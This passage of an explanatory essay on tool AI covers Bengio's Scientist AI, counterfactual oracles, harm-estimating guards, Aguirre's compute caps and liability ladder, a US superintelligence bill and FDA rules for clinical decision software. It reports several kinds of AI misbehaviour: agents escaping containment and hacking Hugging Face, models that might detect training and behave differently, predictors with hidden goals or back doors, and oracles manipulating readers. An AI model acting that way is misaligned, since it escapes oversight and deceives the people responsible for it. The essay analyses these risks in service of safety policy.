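A theory with a hidden agenda should also be longer than the same theory without one. Ten extra bits of instructions make it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered. But the longer theory can still end up more probable if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable as the shorter theory does. Bengio and colleagues accept that the threat needs more research.

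The training text is a harder problem. People with goals wrote most of it. They flatter, advertise and lie, and a network that learns to continue their text may learn to do the same. Bengio proposes rewriting the data as a record of who said what. A brochure's sentence "we are the best hip clinic in the region" becomes "the clinic's brochure claimed that it was the best hip clinic in the region", which is true even if the claim is false. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as plain facts. The system then has to explain why the brochure contains the claim. One possible explanation is always that the claim is true, and another might be that the clinic needs patients. A user can ask whether the clinic is the best and get a probability instead of an imitation of the brochure.

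Outside mathematics and science, however, the data would contain few plain facts, so the system might answer factual questions by repeating what people usually claim. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that every claim in the data trains the network to estimate whether that claim is true, and that one fact often explains what many sources have written. That is reasonable when the sources are independent. If forty websites copied the same press release, the press release explains their agreement as well as the truth of the claim would. Bengio and colleagues treat their assumptions here as things to test. They also list requirements for the rewriting software but don't give a finished algorithm, so their answer to the imitation problem is still incomplete.

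### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system without goals can still affect events, because people act on its answers. If a program tells every patient which hospital will have the shortest wait next month, so many may go there that its wait becomes the longest, which makes the forecast self-negating. A forecast that a bank will fail can be self-fulfilling, because customers who read it may withdraw their money. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating answers, since a useful warning leads them to prevent the harm. But an oracle scored on accuracy scores better with self-fulfilling ones.

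Armstrong, who had argued that tools tend to become agents, later helped to design an oracle without this incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it the counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a figure, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces a forecast.
2. A random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure", which hides the forecast from everyone.
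3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a score of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real figure and scores the forecast against it.

Write *F* for the real figure and *o* for the forecast, and let *E* be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. A suitable score is then:

R = −E × (F − o)²

The oracle gets its best expected score by forecasting the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the forecast. Manipulating readers doesn't improve its score, because the score counts only when nobody reads the forecast. This holds however intelligent the oracle is, as long as it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

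Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 imaginary companies, using a small neural network. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the oracle published a forecast of 6 for a company heading for a profit of 6, the company would make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. An oracle scored on published forecasts could have been exactly right by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have raised the company's profit by 75 per cent.

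The counterfactual oracle avoids that incentive by answering a slightly different question from the one most readers have in mind. The difference hardly matters if one patient asks about a waiting time, but could matter a great deal if ten thousand do. The automatic system must also have access to the true answer, so to score a forecast about whether a treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment even when the forecast is hidden. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

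Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. People always read its answer, so self-fulfilling forecasts remain possible. Combining answers can also defeat the restriction, because two oracles with 32 safe answers each can together produce 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous.

Scientist AI doesn't require any answers to actually be erased, because a user can ask how probable an event would be if nobody saw the answer. The 2026 version can also estimate what would happen after each possible forecast was published. If several forecasts would come true, separate code chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this moves the choice out of the predictor and into that code. Somebody still has to decide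 which possible future to announce, but people can ask whoever writes the criteria to justify them.

### From medical research to safer AI

Scientific research is the best fit for tool AI. In the infection example, the system would look for the test that would best distinguish the two theories, perhaps checking unused implants for bacteria. Hospital staff would run the test and add the result to the data, and the system would update its theories and suggest another test. Bengio and colleagues use this cycle to argue that science doesn't need AI agents, since people can carry out the experiments.

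They would also use Scientist AI for research on AI itself, to find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely and, if so, how. An agent with goals of its own would be a poor adviser on this, because it might recommend code containing a hidden back door. They suggest that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one. As in Karnofsky's procedure, the tool could be a step toward more automation.

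The remaining use is as a guard. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the guard blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit.

### The guard calculation

Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes a software update for its drug pumps. For each of three theories about the update, the guard multiplies the probability that the theory is true by the probability of harm if it is true.

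| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update works as described | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| The update makes some pumps respond slowly | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| The update disables an alarm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.0536 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 0.054. If the limit is 0.01, the guard blocks the update, even though the risk under the most likely theory is only 0.001. About 93 per cent of the average risk comes from a theory that is probably false.

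The drawback of this caution is a 90 per cent chance that the guard has blocked an update whose true risk was within the limit. The hospital can make needless blocks less likely by finding out more. Suppose technicians try the update on a spare pump and the alarm still sounds. This result is 11 times as probable under either of the first two theories as under the third. The probabilities of the theories become 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the average risk falls to about 0.009, and the guard allows the update.

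An average can also understate a risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh the person who is right. It could instead always follow its most pessimistic member, but then one person with an absurd theory could veto everything.

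As a compromise, they find the theory with the largest product and use its probability of harm as the estimate. For the drug pumps this gives 0.5. They proved that, with enough independent data, the true risk is no higher than the estimate, as long as the true theory is among those considered. The proof doesn't give the amount of data needed. Even with a limit of 0.1, this cautious rule would block the update, while the average would allow it. The rule would still block the update after the test on the spare pump, because the alarm theory still has the largest product.

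Doing nothing can be dangerous too. If the old software had a 0.08 chance of causing harm, a guard with a fixed limit would have blocked the safer option. The 2026 version therefore compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it.

### Hidden goals and added goals

Even with all these precautions, training might happen to produce a predictor that behaves as if it had a harmful goal. The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts a limit on the probability of this:

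P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training, all possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many connected questions to keep a dangerous plan going, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. The inequality is simple algebra, so these two claims are the most open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in language, which its written explanations would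 miss. And the theorem doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a guard letting through a faulty pump update because it had too little data.

Users can also add a goal from outside, without retraining the predictor. A program could send the predictor a question about what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues described this danger in 2025 and proposed having a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers. They also called for security measures, laws and treaties, because they didn't believe technical measures were enough.

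The screening works only if the operator leaves it on, and companies have the same commercial reasons to build this agent as any other. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes agents built on top of the predictor as a current direction of its research and accepts that its safety case doesn't cover them.

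### What the guard leaves to people

A guard that blocks actions by itself has some autonomy, even if the predictor inside it has no goals. The hospital's technicians don't approve its decisions to block or allow updates. Bengio answers that people choose how much risk to accept, and that the guard can refer ambiguous or very risky cases to them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* describes a way to do this. The predictor would give a range for the probability of harm instead of a single number, and the guard would then allow the action, block it or refer it to a person.

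Referral could greatly reduce the workload of tired reviewers. In the earlier example, a job needed 18 seconds of machine time and 30 minutes of human review. If a fast guard referred one job in a hundred, the average time per job would fall from 30.3 minutes to 0.6, and the reviewer could still spend half an hour on each referred case.

But the reviewer would see only the cases the guard picked out. If the guard allowed an update that disabled an alarm, the people who chose the guard, set the limit and decided what counts as harm would be more responsible than the technician on duty.

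They would need a way to check the guard, which may be difficult. Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so people who can't follow the agent may not be able to follow the guard either. The system can help by showing the statements behind an estimate. A technician who knows the pumps might then see that the guard had given the alarm theory a probability of 0.1, and explain why that was too high or low. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

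### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero named Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011, among its early donors. A later grant from the Gates Foundation, for work on scientific discovery, brought the total raised to more than US$35 million. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources. By September it had also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

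LawZero's publications on Scientist AI have been mainly theoretical. The research it lists includes an experiment, but on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

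Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, a technique called dropout. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell when it is in training, and could behave differently in use. The experiment supports Bengio's concern about existing models, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI would be any better.

LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind its safety case, but its product is less settled. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and was considering several possible products, starting with a guard for other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, gives 2027 as the target for demonstrating the first working products.

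The short-term version of the guard in the 2025 research plan is an existing language model with some extra training. Only the long-term version would learn from scratch by the new method. If LawZero follows the plan, its first guard will have learned by imitating human text, and the arguments that Scientist AI has no goals won't apply to it.

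## Keep the Future Human: design limits backed by liability

Scientist AI's design would not stop a rival company from building an agent instead. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants the law to prevent this. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. He proposes that governments ban the most powerful AI systems and make companies that build less powerful but still dangerous ones pay for any harm those systems cause, however careful the companies were.

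He argues that the risk is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). People combine all three, so a machine that did the same could replace them. Most software lacks at least one. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, and a small language model can discuss any subject but isn't very good at most of them.

Aguirre defines tool AI as any system that lacks at least one of these properties or has them under guaranteed human control. This definition is broader than Karnofsky's. A self-driving taxi makes its own decisions, but it can only drive, so Aguirre considers it manageable.

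Manageable tools can still cause harm. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and a chainsaw can still cut off a leg. He would regulate some narrow, passive systems more strictly than others, such as a program with expert knowledge of viruses, which could help someone make a weapon even if it only answered questions.

### What human control requires

In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tools, Aguirre divides human control into two parts. One is that people must be central to what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. The hospital-ranking program meets this requirement, but a booking agent that asks the patient to approve only the payment doesn't.

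The other part applies to what the system does by itself. Its makers must guarantee limits on its actions, and a guarantee needs a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Suppose a clinic wants its booking agent to pay a deposit above £500 at most once in a million bookings, or about once a decade at 100,000 bookings a year. Telling the model to keep deposits low would be a poor reason to expect this. A separate payment program that refuses larger amounts would be a much better one, because engineers can test it thoroughly.

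Aguirre would like mathematical proofs of some guarantees, such as that a person can always shut a system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for longer ones. But they can only prove a property that someone has defined exactly, which is easy for "never pays more than £500" and hard for "never chooses the wrong hospital". A guarantee can therefore limit the damage from a bad choice without improving the choice.

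### Caps on computation

Aguirre's firmest limits are on computation, which is easier to measure than danger. Computation is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. He would cap both the computation used to build a system and the speed at which it runs, and set lower thresholds for other rules.

| | Training (FLOP) | Running (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report the system | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
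| Upper limit for lighter liability on grounds of size | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Hard cap | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |

Aguirre cites estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap on training would allow fifty times as much. No model had reached that cap when he published the essay. The cap on speed is tighter than it looks, because a model like OpenAI's o3 could solve some puzzles only about as fast as a person. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on a puzzle that takes a person 10 to 100 seconds, so it needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the proposed cap, to match human speed.

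The count includes the computation used to produce a model's training data. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, uses it to write training examples, and then spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a small model on them. The small model's total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the limit for lighter liability. Without this rule, the company could transfer much of the large model's ability to the small one and report only the 10²⁴ FLOP.

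*How to not build AGI*, Aguirre's chapter on enforcement, explains that governments could apply the caps through a handful of companies. Only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the great majority of them. Manufacturers could design each chip to stop working unless it regularly received a signed permit. A regulator could then shut down a model by withholding permits from the chips that run it.

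He also accepts that the caps would become less effective over time. He cites evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁶ in two and a half years, and could then qualify for lighter liability. An international agency could lower the thresholds to compensate. But computing also gets cheaper, so lower thresholds would eventually cover fairly ordinary computers.

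### The liability ladder

Below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and regulation, which both become stricter as a system gains properties.

| The system is strong in | Liability for harm | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Ordinary | None |
| One | Ordinary, with an easy claim to exemption | Possibly an approved safety case before release, depending on the use |
| Two | Ordinary, if the developer shows which property is missing | Registration before training; an approved safety case and independent audits before release |
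| All three | Strict, joint and several, unless the developer can guarantee control | Approval before training; guaranteed limits on major harm and a permanent off-switch before release |
| Any, if above a compute cap | | A ban until countries agree to lift the cap |

The law would treat building or running a system with all three properties as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. American law already holds companies strictly liable for such activities, including some work with explosives. Aguirre thinks fault is a poor test here because many firms contribute to a system and nobody fully understands how it works. The developer and the company hosting the system would be jointly and severally liable, but ordinary users wouldn't. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

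A **safe harbour** exempts a party that meets certain conditions from a stricter liability rule. Developers could claim one for a system that is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. They would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system qualifies, and get an agency or accredited auditor to approve it. For a small system, credible estimates of its computation would be enough.

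Normally, a patient harmed by a booking agent has to show that somebody was careless. Aguirre's rules would shift the burden of proof to the developer of a powerful agent, who would have to show in advance that the agent qualified for the ordinary liability rules.

### What a firm would choose

Suppose a firm can sell either an agent that earns £10 million or a tool that earns £7 million. The agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing £600 million of harm, which is £6 million on average. The tool has a 1 per cent chance of causing £100 million of harm, or £1 million on average. The firm's expected profit is:

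income − (probability of harm × amount the firm would have to pay)

| Expected profit, £ million | Agent | Tool | The firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | 7 | The agent |
| Full strict liability | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | The tool |
| Strict liability, but the firm's assets are only 100 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 − 1 = 6 | The agent |

Without liability, the firm sells the agent and leaves other people to bear the harm. Full strict liability makes the tool more profitable than the agent. The tool is also better for society, because its income exceeds its average harm by £6 million, compared with £4 million for the agent.

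A firm with £100 million can't lose more than that. It would pay the full cost of the tool's accident but only a sixth of the cost of the agent's, leaving the victims to bear the other £500 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Bankruptcy works like free insurance against the largest losses, so the product that could do the most damage gets the biggest subsidy. The firm would need assets of more than £400 million before the tool became more profitable than the agent, since 10 − (1% × 400) = 6.

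The safe harbour would help a little. If the tool qualifies and the firm takes reasonable care, the firm pays nothing for accidents and expects to earn the full £7 million. It then prefers the tool once its assets exceed £300 million. But the people the tool injures would bear their own losses.

Victims also have to win their cases. If they recover their losses only half the time, even a rich firm expects to pay £3 million for the agent and £0.5 million for the tool, so the agent is still more profitable, at £7 million against £6.5 million. Under full strict liability, the tool is more profitable only if victims recover their losses more than 60 per cent of the time, which is more likely when they don't have to prove carelessness.

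Joint and several liability makes it more likely that somebody can pay. If the company hosting the agent has £10 billion, victims can collect the full £600 million from it, so the host has good reason to charge the agent's maker for the risk. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. An insurer would have to charge at least £6 million to cover the agent and £1 million to cover the tool, if it could tell which was more dangerous. Punitive damages are another possible remedy. But no payment rule can fully deter a firm from causing a disaster that would bankrupt every defendant and insurer, or leave no courts to hear the case.

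Aguirre concedes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk". He still wants to start with liability because developers are already liable for some harm, so lawmakers could clarify and strengthen the rules quickly. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. He would also let judges order a company to stop dangerous work, a remedy that doesn't depend on how much money the company has. Later, a regulator would license AI systems, much as other regulators approve aircraft and medicines.

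### A self-driving car and a coding assistant

The ladder depends on identifying which properties a system has. Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks with real effects and little supervision, or if people can easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new skills. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

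A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. If it drives as well as an expert, it is strong in two of the three properties, so its maker would have to register it and get a safety case approved. The stricter liability would not apply because the car is narrow, but its maker would still have to follow existing regulations for self-driving cars.

That makes sense if the aim is to prevent a machine from taking over, since a car can't do much beyond driving. It does less for a pedestrian whose leg the car breaks, who needs compensation however narrow the car's abilities are. If the ordinary rules require proof of fault, the pedestrian may have to find that proof in software that only the manufacturer can inspect.

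Coding assistants are harder to classify. Aguirre listed advanced ones as examples of tool AI in March 2025. An assistant that suggests a few lines for a programmer to accept fits that description, but many assistants now edit files and run programs by themselves. Their models can also discuss law and medicine, and Aguirre classed GPT-4 as strongly general and o3 as strongly intelligent. A 2026 coding agent with such a model therefore seems to combine all three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

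The developer of a coding assistant built on a general model would struggle to claim most of the safe harbours. Aguirre counts a system as narrow only if its makers designed and trained it for a fixed, limited set of tasks, so a general model told to discuss only code doesn't qualify. An assistant that only displays suggestions isn't passive if a small change would let it act. The developer's best chance would be to guarantee control, perhaps by running the assistant on a sealed copy of the project, with no internet access, and having a programmer approve each change before it goes live.

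The word "easily" is open to dispute. Aguirre says GPT-4 was not strongly autonomous, yet by 2023 hobbyists had connected it to AutoGPT, a program that let it set itself tasks and try to complete them, though it often got stuck. A regulator would have to decide how well such a modification must work before it counts.

The leading models of 2026 are clearer cases, and on Aguirre's tests they belong in the class that needs approval before training. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. Those agents were plainly not passive. It is harder to say whether any current model is what Aguirre calls "full AGI", a system that can do roughly all human mental work at expert level without help.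 Outsiders also can't easily tell which models exceed the compute cap, since the leading companies rarely publish the figures.

### Precursor traits in an American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, tries to draw a similar line with criminal law. The bill has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

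What the first definition covers depends on which humans it refers to. Aguirre notes that people's abilities vary too much for there to be a single human level, and that GPT-4 matched or beat typical people on many academic and professional exams when it came out in 2023. Read literally, the definition might cover a chatbot that hardly anyone would call superintelligent.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping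 to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions.

Each trait is a reasonable concern in a powerful agent, but much weaker systems may also have one. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, and an AI system that installs its own updates arguably modifies its own functions. The trait about research is a matter of degree. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason notes that people could disagree about whether doubling counts as "greatly", but that the ban covers systems that automate research without that qualifier.

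The same article points out that Sanders and Casar described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw some of today's leading models. Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and in November he suggested a narrower one aimed at AI that builds better AI.

Aguirre's ladder is more lenient than the Act in borderline cases. A system with only one of the properties faces light rules, and a developer who is unsure can apply for a safe harbour. Under the Act, one trait is enough for a ban, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. A vague boundary matters more when the penalty is prison than when it is a larger insurance bill. Measurable tests would help, such as the share of a research project that a system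 can complete unaided, though companies might then design their models to score just below the limit.

### Benefits and jobs under the limits

Supporters of tool AI have to show that people would still get most of what they want from AI. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, explored this in a 2025 scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. It describes a future up to 2035 in which developers concentrate on powerful, controllable systems with little ability to act alone. Expert contributors included Aguirre and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

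Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. A reader noted that only one of 39 respondents to a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had supported banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that people mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage, in which society would learn to use tools first and keep the option of building AGI later. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenario as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction, so the interviews are weak evidence that companies would choose this path.

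Aguirre argues that better tools would let millions of existing scientists do much of what people hope AGI will do. Narrow systems are already superhuman at some scientific predictions. He admits that some cures would arrive later, which he calls "a real cost", but says almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until AGI was safe.

People who die during the delay would miss the benefits of AGI. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a third of those deaths, a five-year delay would mean 100 million more deaths, or about 1.25 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous will readily accept the delay, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand will not. If tools could prevent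 most of the same deaths, far fewer people would die because of the delay.

Economists including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have argued for "pro-worker" AI, which makes workers' skills more valuable instead of replacing the workers. This overlaps with tool AI, but a system can be one without being the other. If a hospital-ranking program lets one clerk do the work of five, that clerk still makes every decision, but the other four may lose their jobs. A robot that fetches linen without supervision is an agent, yet it could give nurses more time for patients.

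Aguirre expects tool AI to displace many workers, though fewer than AGI would. He suggests a basic income or a share in productive assets, and payments to people whose work helped train the models. Foresight's scenario includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. These policies would support people who lose work, whereas pro-worker AI is meant to keep people's work valuable. Aguirre's ladder measures danger, not the effect on wages, so it gives an employer little guidance on which of two tools would do that.

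### Rival states

A country that restricts its own companies may worry that another country will build what it has banned. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Some supporters of a ban share this concern. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues that a plan cannot prevent superintelligence if it leaves China free to build it.

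Aguirre replies that the winner of the race wouldn't control what it had built, but this gives a government good reason to stop only if it believes him. He accepts that major powers have seldom been prevented from developing a technology they badly wanted, so the United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence was against its own interests. A treaty would then let each verify the other's compliance with the caps. Until there is a treaty, he suggests that the United States pause training above the cap and warn that it may resume if other countries don't follow.

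Chip controls make such a treaty easier to verify than a promise about software, but they would need constant updating and would probably raise objections about surveillance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that its drafters believed would work technically if countries adopted it at once. They warned that new methods of building AI could weaken it, and that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

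A country doesn't have to wait for a treaty to adopt liability rules, and it could apply them to any company that sells AI systems there, including foreign companies. But if a foreign developer keeps no assets in the country, a victim who wins in court may have trouble collecting the money, and the developer has much the same incentive as the firm with only £100 million.

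## Diagnostic software: doctors who must be able to check the advice

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act changed the American legal definition of a medical device to exclude some software that helps doctors make decisions, on the condition that a doctor can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and has to clear or approve many of them before anyone can sell them. The maker of exempt software doesn't have to prove to the FDA that it works. The law relies instead on a professional who can look at the reasons for a recommendation and decide whether to follow it.

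### The four criteria

The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how it interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
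3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The first two criteria limit what goes into the software. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. The third excludes software that advises patients directly.

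The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by listing the data the software uses and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it, and on which patients. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient with each piece of advice, and note any that are missing. A doctor could then notice that the makers had tested the software mainly on younger people, or that it lacked the results of a recent blood test. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem when no alert appears.

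The FDA has become more permissive about the third criterion. Its earlier guidance, which Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* dates to September 2022, treated a single specific diagnosis or treatment as an attempt to direct the doctor, so software could qualify only if it offered a list. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute.

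In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would no longer enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can now suggest a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The statute hasn't changed, so a later administration could start enforcing the rules again.

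The new policy makes checking a little harder. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show the runners-up along with its first choice, which helps a reader notice when the first choice is wrong. Software that shows only one answer leaves out alternatives the reader might have wanted to consider.

All four criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the explanations, but nobody has to show that doctors read them.

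### An alert, an image and a chatbot

| | Drug-interaction alert | Image classifier | Language model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable data? | Yes | No | Yes, if the doctor enters only text and single results |
| Recommendation to a professional? | Yes | No, if it gives a definite diagnosis | Yes, if it offers options, or one answer when the others are highly improbable |
| Can the doctor review the basis? | Yes, by reading the drug's label | Makes no difference | Doubtful |
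| Probable result | Exempt | A device | Depends on the explanation |

If a doctor prescribes a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, to a patient with asthma and a program warns against it, the doctor can confirm the warning in a minute by checking the drug's official label. The FDA lists this kind of alert as exempt, along with a program that points out low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin. But a program that detects digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because the decision is urgent and the instruction is specific.

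A program that analyzes a photograph of a mole and labels it malignant counts as a medical device, no matter how well it explains its results. Offering a ranked list of possible diagnoses doesn't change that. Software that analyzes a radiologist's written report on a scan and suggests follow-up tests can be exempt, because a person has already looked at the image.

Language models are the hardest case. The guidance doesn't mention them, but it describes software that takes a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results and suggests possible diagnoses. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce device rules against such software if it meets the other criteria, including that doctors can independently review the basis for its suggestions.

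A general chatbot would struggle to meet that criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases recommends follow-up after a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The program fails the criterion because doctors can't see which information it took from the patient's record, whether its makers kept the training and test data separate, or which factors most influenced the result. Doctors can't see these things for most chatbots either. A chatbot can write a persuasive reason for each diagnosis, but that reason may not be how it reached the answer.

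Software that quotes the relevant guideline and shows which of the patient's results match it has a much better claim to the exemption, because the doctor can confirm both. Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* whether software could explain itself in terms a doctor can understand. But a doctor can often judge the advice without following the calculation behind it, just as a driver can judge a route on Google Maps.

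### Doctors who accept wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested how well doctors check advice that is sometimes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

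The doctors with sound advice gave the right main diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, and those with partly wrong advice in 76.1 per cent. Their average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9 and 73.3 per cent. The second group's advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so these averages understate the effect of the mistakes. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group was right about 62 per cent of the time on the other three, since (90.5 + 61.7) / 2 = 76.1.

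Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than trust in bad advice. A doctor who ignored every recommendation might also have scored below 90.5 per cent.

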